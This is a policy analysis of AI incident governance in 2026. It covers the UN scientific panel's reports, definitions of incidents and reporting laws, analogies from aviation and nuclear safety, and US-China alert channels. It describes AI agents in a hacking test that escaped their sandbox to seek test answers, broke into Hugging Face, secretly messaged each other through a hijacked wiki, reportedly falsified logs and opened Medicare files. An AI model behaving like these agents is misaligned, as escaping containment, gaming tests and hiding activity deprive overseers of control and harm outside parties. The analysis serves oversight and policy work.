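|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1 July 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 3 February 2026 (second edition) |
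| Speed | About three months' work | About two months after the incident | About a year after the first edition |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in seven domains | One incident and the risk of losing control of AI agents | Risks of general-purpose AI |
| Main evidence | Published research | Company disclosures, METR's investigation, published research | Published research (1,451 references) |
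| Recommendations | None | None | None |

Lennon and Mohamed (2026) reported for the UN's news service, in *Putting humans at the centre*, that the Panel was still preparing its first in-person meeting in April 2026. The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. By comparison, the UN's climate panel took more than seven years to complete its last full assessment, in March 2023.

The preliminary report covers subjects from cyberattacks to child safety in only about 60 pages. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Ressa's three-point summary: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." The Panel also notes that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places and that economic studies favour large firms and formal jobs, which are gaps that an assessment of existing research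 can't fill.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its website that its next annual report is due at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. If the time horizon of AI models doubled every four months, it would grow nearly sixfold between the previous report and that one. The Panel uses thematic briefs to cover events in between.

### What the thematic brief concludes

The first brief deals with the break-in at Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* calls the break-in one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control. The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own.

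The argument starts from a distinction between mistakes and misalignment. A system makes a mistake when it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and developers can often fix this by making it more competent. A misaligned system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, so greater competence can make the problem worse. For example, if an agent has learned to look for the answers to a hacking test instead of doing the hacking, a more skilled version will find them sooner and leave fewer traces. The Panel explains how training can produce such behaviour through reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the way the reward is set.

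According to Bengio, loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and all three were present in this case. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes passages that list failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The Panel concludes that developers need to combine several layers of safeguards, and that stopping these agents does not show that humans could stop more capable ones.

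The Panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This reasoning is sound, but it leaves governments without a basis for deciding how much to spend on this risk compared with others.

Members also reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, and presented their practices as options, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Qinghua Lu, a member who works on AI engineering, warned that these practices may not be enough once agents become harder to monitor. The Panel also considered legal liability and insurance, but thought it would be hard to prove what caused a harm, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm.

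Options are hard to keep separate from recommendations. Lu said in the press release that "we need to" adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones, and the news agency dpa-AFX presented the brief as a demand under the headline *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

### The older report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023, with Bengio as chair and the United Kingdom as secretariat. More than 100 independent experts wrote the 220-page second edition, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary by the think tank BISI. Nominees of more than 30 countries, the EU and other international organisations advise the writers. Bengio's team also published two short updates in 2025, one in October on new capabilities and what they mean for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk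 management.

The two bodies overlap most on agents, cyberattacks, testing and loss of control. The UN Panel also covers jobs, education, culture and human rights. Both record disagreement by describing a range of views. The first edition of the Safety Report, published in January 2025, reports that some experts thought loss of control within several years implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The UN Panel's brief reports that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others dismiss both as highly unlikely. Neither passage gives the number of experts who hold each view.

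Before the UN Panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued for two separate kinds of report in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The UN would produce broad reports every few years with governments deeply involved, because governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to produce. A separate group of scientists would report every year on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientist-led process inside the UN might dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

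The General Assembly created roughly what they had warned against. The preliminary report's breadth partly supports their worry about dilution, but the thematic brief does not, since it covers a single risk in detail. Involving governments more closely might not have won over the United States, because it objected to the UN's role in AI as such.

### Does consensus blunt the findings?

Ressa told reporters that the Panel had been deliberately cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. That standard could exclude a troubling result from a single laboratory just when a warning would be most useful. The climate panel can wait for more studies, but an AI model may be obsolete by the time anyone repeats the experiment.

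The Panel wrote its preliminary report by consensus, but still gave strong warnings. It wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members did not have to endorse every point, and no government could remove a sentence.

The more serious drawback of consensus is that it can hide disagreements. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the British delegate urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The preliminary report's disclaimer mentions broad agreement without identifying the points that members disputed. A list of those points, with the reasons on each side, would help governments more than hedged wording does.

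### Evidence that stays inside companies

The Panel concedes in its preliminary report that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Published research also goes out of date while assessors write. OpenAI announced striking results for its o3 model after the first Safety Report was finished, and Bengio had to add a note about them. In July 2026 the Panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. By November the latest reported figure was 3.6 months, just below that range.

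The brief is the best reply to this objection because the Panel examined a real incident within about two months. UN Secretary-General António Guterres then invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage further with the Panel. Still, the Panel could work quickly only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the break-in and METR had investigated it. Without the companies' disclosures, the Panel would have had little to assess.

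Confidential briefings could narrow the gap, but readers could not check findings based on them. Governments might also hesitate to let experts from 37 countries see how a model finds flaws in software. Laws requiring companies to publish more would probably help the Panel more than private access.

### One scientist in two bodies

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and the two draw on much of the same research. A minister who reads similar warnings from both might treat them as more independent than they are.

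Pouget and colleagues listed sharing experts as one promising way to link two reports, since the UN could then use the other group's technical knowledge. Bengio is one of 40 members on the Panel and works with more than 100 writers on the Safety Report, so he can't dictate either text. These are good reasons to accept the overlap, but agreement between the two bodies still isn't strong corroboration. Replacing one of the chairs would help only partly, because both groups would still depend on the same published studies.

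### How alarming should a scientific panel sound?

When the Panel presented its brief on 21 September, a reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had warned that the people building AI think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Joëlle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", The Straits Times reported in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa rejected both talk of killer robots and the view that the risk doesn't matter. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, but also to discuss openly how severe the risks are.

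The three members differed more in emphasis than in substance. The Panel's press release that day was less restrained. It described an "insidious and grave concern" about training methods and said the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling", a word that news outlets picked up.

Other critics think the Panel misdescribed the problem. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what their design led them to do, because OpenAI had given them a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They object to a passage in which agents "willingly" risk their reward to benefit the group, arguing that such language shifts responsibility from the company to the model. They prefer corporate liability, which doesn't require accepting a disputed theory of catastrophe. Nguyen, Meyer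 and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, add that talk of rogue agents can hamper official investigations.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had made a similar point in July, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She said the fault lay in the reward function (the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour) for a task the system "was directed and given access to do".

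The Panel anticipated part of this criticism. It explained in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour that follows from corporate choices, and in its press release it named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Khlaaf's explanation is also close to the Panel's, because a faulty reward function is a common cause of reward hacking. A court could hold OpenAI liable for the damage without finding out whether its next model would behave the same way.

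The critics have a stronger case against particular words. Investigators can check in the logs whether agents passed messages to each other or altered records, but not whether an agent was willing. The Panel's findings would be just as useful to governments without the claim that an agent was willing.

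## What counts as a serious AI incident, and who investigates it

Most legal definitions of a serious AI incident depend on the damage done, so an event can show that a developer's safeguards failed and still not count. For example, California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in that the UN Panel studied, even though agents had taken control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. When an event does count, the developer usually investigates itself.

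### The incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents left the test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July.

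OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own research network on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of the connection the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 26 August it published its report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a joint review.

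A case in Australia took much longer to come out. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. They used it for two months to pass messages to each other in roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it.

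Other organisations had trouble with tests too:

- Anthropic disclosed in late July that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports.
- Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.
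- In a UK AISI exercise in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real software developers.
- Google DeepMind had disclosed no such case when the San Francisco broadcaster KQED looked into the question that month. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that this doesn't mean it had none.

### Harm, near misses and catastrophes

The OECD's definitions are the broadest. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. beSpacific, a legal research blog, quotes the list of harms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, an agent's attempt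 to shut down a hospital's computers would be an incident if it succeeded and a patient suffered, but a hazard if a technician stopped the agent in time.

Both terms have a "serious" version, and a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society is an AI disaster. The agent's intentions don't affect the classification, so the break-in can still count as an incident even though a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own account of it told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

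None of this is binding, and OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to cover. The OECD's common reporting framework, summarised in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, has 29 criteria for describing an incident. If Australia and Germany both used it, they could compare their records of similar events, but they couldn't compare totals if only one of them counted hazards.

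The EU's AI Act has a narrower definition, which SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* quotes in full. A serious incident must lead to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not qualify. The word "irreversible" could also exclude many disruptions, since engineers can repair most power cuts. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a comparison of the Act with the OECD's terms, warns that authorities may judge the threshold for seriousness differently.

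The Act has two sets of reporting rules. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, but EU lawmakers have postponed most duties for these systems to December 2027 or later. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires their developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. It also counts major cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, as serious incidents, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

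California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is a death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights, and another is a death or injury caused by loss of control. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

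New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how legislators rewrote it to match California's law more closely. They kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Are foreign governments told? |
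|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | Each country decides | None | No duty; a shared format |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm as defined in the Act | Provider of a high-risk system to the authority of the member state where it happened, which notifies the Commission | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to tell countries outside the EU |
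| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | The same harms; the code adds major cybersecurity breaches | Developer to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: no undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No duty to tell countries outside the EU |
| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Not among the recipients the law lists |
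| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Developer to an office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | The office may inform "other governmental entities"; the law doesn't mention foreign ones |

### Two cases under these rules

Reporting periods generally start when the company learns of an incident, not when it happens. For Hugging Face, the table below counts from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection. For the Medicare portal, it counts from the day of the incident, on the assumption that OpenAI noticed that day.

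| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | 25 July, to the AI Office, if the duty covers the models involved | 23 June, to the AI Office, if the breach counts as serious |
| California | No report, according to the state; otherwise 4 August | Probably no report; otherwise 3 July |
| New York, if already in force | Probably no report; otherwise 23 July | Probably no report; otherwise 21 June |

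OpenAI appears to have met the European deadline for reporting the Hugging Face incident. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, and The Financial Express reports that, according to a Commission official, OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public. It is less clear that OpenAI was required to report it, because the Act may not cover models that are not on sale, and The Next Web notes that the model mainly responsible was internal. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was selling a version of it. OpenAI says that one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server. The Commission could therefore argue that the duty to report applied, at least to that model's part in the attack.

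The deputy director of homeland security at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. Nobody had died and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. That exclusion does not appear to cover OpenAI's evaluation, which was designed to measure hacking, although KQED says it does. Since agents reportedly falsified logs, a stricter regulator might have tried to use the clause, but it would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

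Even on the strictest reading, the rules would have required reports on the Medicare case to go to authorities in the EU, California or New York, but would not have required anyone to tell the Australian government. Data breach laws fill this gap only partly. Australia's law requires the organisation that holds the personal data to notify, which is little help if that organisation hasn't noticed the intrusion.

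Shorter reporting deadlines would not solve this, because a company can't report what it hasn't detected. In the wiki case, neither OpenAI nor the AI Office found the agents. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, whose spokesman declined to say when it arrived. The Next Web also doubts that any deadline clearly applied, since nobody had demonstrated measurable harm.

### Should developers report near misses?

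Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of its models exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments before the models reached Hugging Face. Those earlier events look like what the OECD calls hazards. If OpenAI had been required to report them in June, a regulator could have asked why the tests were still running.

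There are good reasons to keep the legal trigger narrow. AI agents often try forbidden methods during training, and a regulator that received every case would have trouble finding the important ones. Reports of unpatched flaws would also help attackers. But a narrow trigger leaves out useful information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for incident reports that include discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. Ten near misses may be more useful than one disaster for all of these purposes.

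Aviation handles minor events separately. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. A similar system for AI could require a quick report when someone is harmed and a regular confidential summary of near misses. California already has part of such a system. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but the summary need not list individual escapes.

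OpenAI has asked for stricter rules since the break-in. In August it urged California to toughen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. In September it said the industry had no established standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. It also promised its own disclosure framework, but that would leave OpenAI to decide which events are worth reporting.

### Who investigates now

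Under Article 73, the provider must investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. Signatories of the EU code must include a root cause analysis in their reports, send updates every four weeks and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. California asks for the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use.

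The AI Office can ask follow-up questions or test a model. California's office reviews the reports it receives, keeps them out of the public record and publishes anonymized totals once a year. None of these rules provides for an independent team to investigate what happened.

The review by METR and Redwood Research came closest to an independent investigation. It is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, and was published 37 days after OpenAI had traced the break-in to its agents. But OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the missed warnings came before that week, and OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face after it. The reviewers could explain how the agents had worked together, but OpenAI itself explained why its staff had not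 stopped them earlier.

### How aviation investigates accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets out how states investigate air accidents. The sole aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and the annex explicitly excludes apportioning blame or liability from that aim. Courts and prosecutors can still deal with blame in separate proceedings. This separation would suit AI, because an investigator could explain an agent's behaviour without deciding who pays for the damage.

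An investigation proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The state where the accident happened leads the investigation. It notifies the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each of them may appoint a representative to take part.
2. The lead state sends out a preliminary report within 30 days. This contains early facts and need not identify a cause.
3. It circulates a draft of the final report, and the other states have 60 days to comment. If the lead state rejects their comments, they can ask it to attach them.
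4. It publishes the final report within 12 months if possible. States that receive safety recommendations must say within 90 days what they will do about them.

Annex 13 also covers serious incidents, such as near collisions, in which an accident nearly happened. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, since the regulator's mistakes may be part of the cause. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers and airlines contribute staff and technical knowledge, but the Board controls the investigation and writes the conclusions. An AI investigator would need a similar arrangement, because few outsiders understand a developer's internal systems.

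Investigations often take longer than the timetable allows. Ethiopia published a preliminary report on the 737 MAX crash within 30 days, but didn't publish its final report until December 2022, almost four years after the crash. American investigators disagreed with parts of the final report and published their comments themselves.

### When the investigator is also responsible

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran, which was in charge of the investigation under Annex 13, denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft.

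Iran followed many of the formal steps, publishing preliminary findings within 30 days and allowing foreign representatives to take part. However, more than six months passed before experts read the flight recorders in Paris. Iran's final report in March 2021 attributed the attack to an air defence unit that had misaligned its equipment and mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that Iran had not explained the underlying reasons or given evidence for its account. Canada had lost 55 citizens but had no power to question the soldiers or their commanders.

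Annex 13 does allow the lead state to delegate an investigation. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, the country with the most victims. The Dutch Safety Board identified the type of missile and found that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace before the crash. Ukrainian investigators might have been more reluctant to reach the second conclusion, and fewer people would have believed them if they had cleared Ukraine. But delegation is voluntary, and Iran did not delegate its investigation.

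For AI, the conflict of interest would be greatest if a government's own agent caused the harm, but it could also arise if a government protected a national champion. Giving the lead to the state where the harm occurred would work less well than in aviation, because wreckage and flight recorders usually lie near the crash, while an AI developer keeps the logs. Under an AI version of Annex 13, Australia would lead the Medicare investigation. It could establish which files the agent had opened, but it would need OpenAI's records to find out why, and probably American help if OpenAI refused. An AI treaty would therefore have to oblige the developer's home state to preserve and hand over evidence, as well as giving it a seat in the investigation. An international registry of incidents would need the same records.

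### Rating severity after Fukushima

In 1990, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a public scale for comparing nuclear events, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below it.

Officials rate a nuclear event by its effects on people and the environment, by damage to barriers inside the plant, and by how many layers of protection failed. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's overall rating. An event that harms nobody can reach level 3 on the last criterion alone. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain released no radiation but reached level 3 because it disabled several safety systems.

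The state where an event occurs rates its severity. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident level 4. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the maximum, on 12 April. The head of the French nuclear safety authority had already suggested level 6 on 15 March. Most of the radiation had escaped in March, so the final change mainly reflected a new estimate of the total release.

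The late upgrade hurt public trust more than the emergency response. By the evening of 12 March, Japan had ordered people within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave, and that decision didn't depend on INES. Governments should also keep emergency decisions about AI separate from severity ratings. If they waited for an agreed severity level before disconnecting an agent, they would act too late.

### What an AI severity scale would have to rank

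Actual harm is the obvious starting point for judging how serious an incident is, but different kinds of harm are hard to compare. Officials would have to decide how many stolen medical records are as serious as one injury, or how long a hospital's computers must be down before the outage ranks above a large fraud. Existing laws largely avoid these comparisons by listing kinds of harm without ranking them.

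A scale based only on harm would put the wiki case near the bottom, even though agents had communicated there for two months without their developer stopping them, which suggests that the developer's monitoring was weak. A useful scale would also need to measure how far agents went beyond their permitted limits, how long they stayed there, how many safeguards failed and whether anyone could stop them. The Hugging Face case would score much higher on these measures than on injuries. The Medicare case is harder to place without knowing what the files contained and whether OpenAI had noticed the agent at the time.

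The scale would also need to account for how easily an event could happen again. A damaged reactor stays in one place, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model, each with the same fault. If the model is on sale, customers in many countries may be using it before anyone understands what went wrong. The same escape should probably rank higher if the model is a widely used product than if it is a research model that the developer can shut down in an afternoon.

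Taking the highest rating, as INES does, would keep a low harm score from hiding a serious near miss. But a single number could make a harmless escape look equal to an attack that injured people. Publishing separate ratings for harm and loss of control would be clearer, though less convenient for headlines.

Early ratings would often be wrong. On 16 July, the Hugging Face break-in looked like an attack by an unknown outsider using AI agents. Four days later, it turned out to involve a leading developer that had failed to contain its own test. The damage was the same, but the second description is much more worrying as a sign of loss of control. Officials would need to label the first rating as provisional and set a date for revising it. Someone other than the developer or its home government would also need the power to challenge the result.

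## How one government warns another

Officials can revise a severity rating for weeks, but a warning to another country is most useful in the first hours, usually before anyone knows the cause. Countries have had a treaty on such warnings for nuclear accidents since 1986. The closest equivalent for AI is a channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. By early December, neither government had publicly confirmed that the channel was working.

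### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearest town the next afternoon but told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm. Staff first suspected a leak in their own plant. Other Nordic stations also measured raised radiation levels, and the wind pattern suggested a source in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials, who at first denied knowing of any accident. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, the state news agency TASS announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor.

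Nearly 68 hours had passed since the explosion. Governments downwind had lost time they could have used to tell farmers to keep cattle indoors and parents to avoid fresh milk.

Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Its first seven articles contain the main duties:

- Article 1 sets the trigger. An accident counts if it releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The article covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and several uses of radioactive sources.
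- Article 2 requires the state responsible for the facility to notify "forthwith" the countries that the accident may affect, as well as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location.
- Article 3 leaves the reporting of all other nuclear accidents voluntary. This mainly concerns nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report accidents with those too.
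- Article 4 requires the IAEA to pass the warning on.
- Article 5 lists what must follow, including the "assumed or established" cause, the size and type of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures. The state has to send updates, and can mark information as confidential.
- Article 6 requires it to answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.
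- Article 7 requires each state to name a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

The convention does not define "forthwith" in hours. It makes fast warnings possible by requiring a state to warn others when a release is likely but hasn't happened yet, and by letting the state report an assumed cause without waiting for an investigation.

The weak point of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is that the state where an accident happens decides whether it could matter abroad, and the convention provides no inspectors or penalties. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. Later studies pointed to the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which denied an accident. The levels in most of Europe were harmless, so it is unclear whether Article 1 required a warning.

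### Hotlines and accident agreements

A hotline lets governments talk but does not oblige them to report anything. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between their leaders had taken hours to send, decode and translate. The hotline used teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages leave less room for misunderstanding.

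On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, the Soviet government might have taken the aircraft for the start of an American intervention.

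In 1971 the two governments added an agreement on accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each had to act in a way that made misinterpretation less likely. They would use the hotline for urgent messages.

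Neither arrangement helps if one side won't talk. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon asked the same day for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, although the two defence ministries had shared a direct telephone link since 2008. The Chinese defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

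Regular meetings can stop for the same reason. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, talks on preventing accidents between the two countries' ships and aircraft stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024. When the talks stopped, China was holding large exercises around Taiwan, and the risk of a collision was unusually high.

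Washington and Moscow have also had a more routine link since 1988, through two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Duty officers there use fixed formats to exchange notices of events such as missile launches. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the link for cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the United States used it to warn Russia against interfering in its presidential election. Russia received the message but continued to deny any involvement.

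### From Woodside to Washington

US-China talks on AI go back to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also restored the military contacts that China had suspended. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. That agreement covered each country's own forces and did not create a way for one country to report an accident to the other.

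Concern about AI-run cyberattacks grew in April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack. A model with that skill could threaten Chinese networks as well as American ones, whoever was using it. Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue in May. Mythos may have helped prompt that agreement, but the timing alone does not prove it.

On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Bessent, however, told CNBC that he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent said the two governments should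 reach an understanding on risks including runaway agents and non-state actors.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within the trade talks. The ministry's statement, as reported in the state-run Global Times article *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention an emergency line. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

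The White House published its fact sheet late that night. In it, the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue that would next meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese version followed on 26 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes a channel for "AI-related incidents" and places the next round of dialogue in November.

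The difference between "SI" and "AI" probably doesn't affect which events the channel covers. More importantly, both versions describe a channel for communication and, as reported, contain no promise to warn. Bessent came closer to one in his speech of 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the channel would ensure that either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, but that would not oblige either side to do so.

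### Shenzhen and after

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The next day Bessent announced an understanding that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Washington has not said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, according to Centrum.cz. China's account of the meeting does not mention specific limits on military systems.

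None of this put the incident channel into operation. After the meeting, The Straits Times reported that the two countries had agreed "in principle to explore" incident notification, but that its scope and operation were unclear. That is weaker than September's agreement to establish a channel. 聯合新聞網's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範* reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted AI regulated for safety and would work on sensible rules, but his remarks did not settle how the channel would work.

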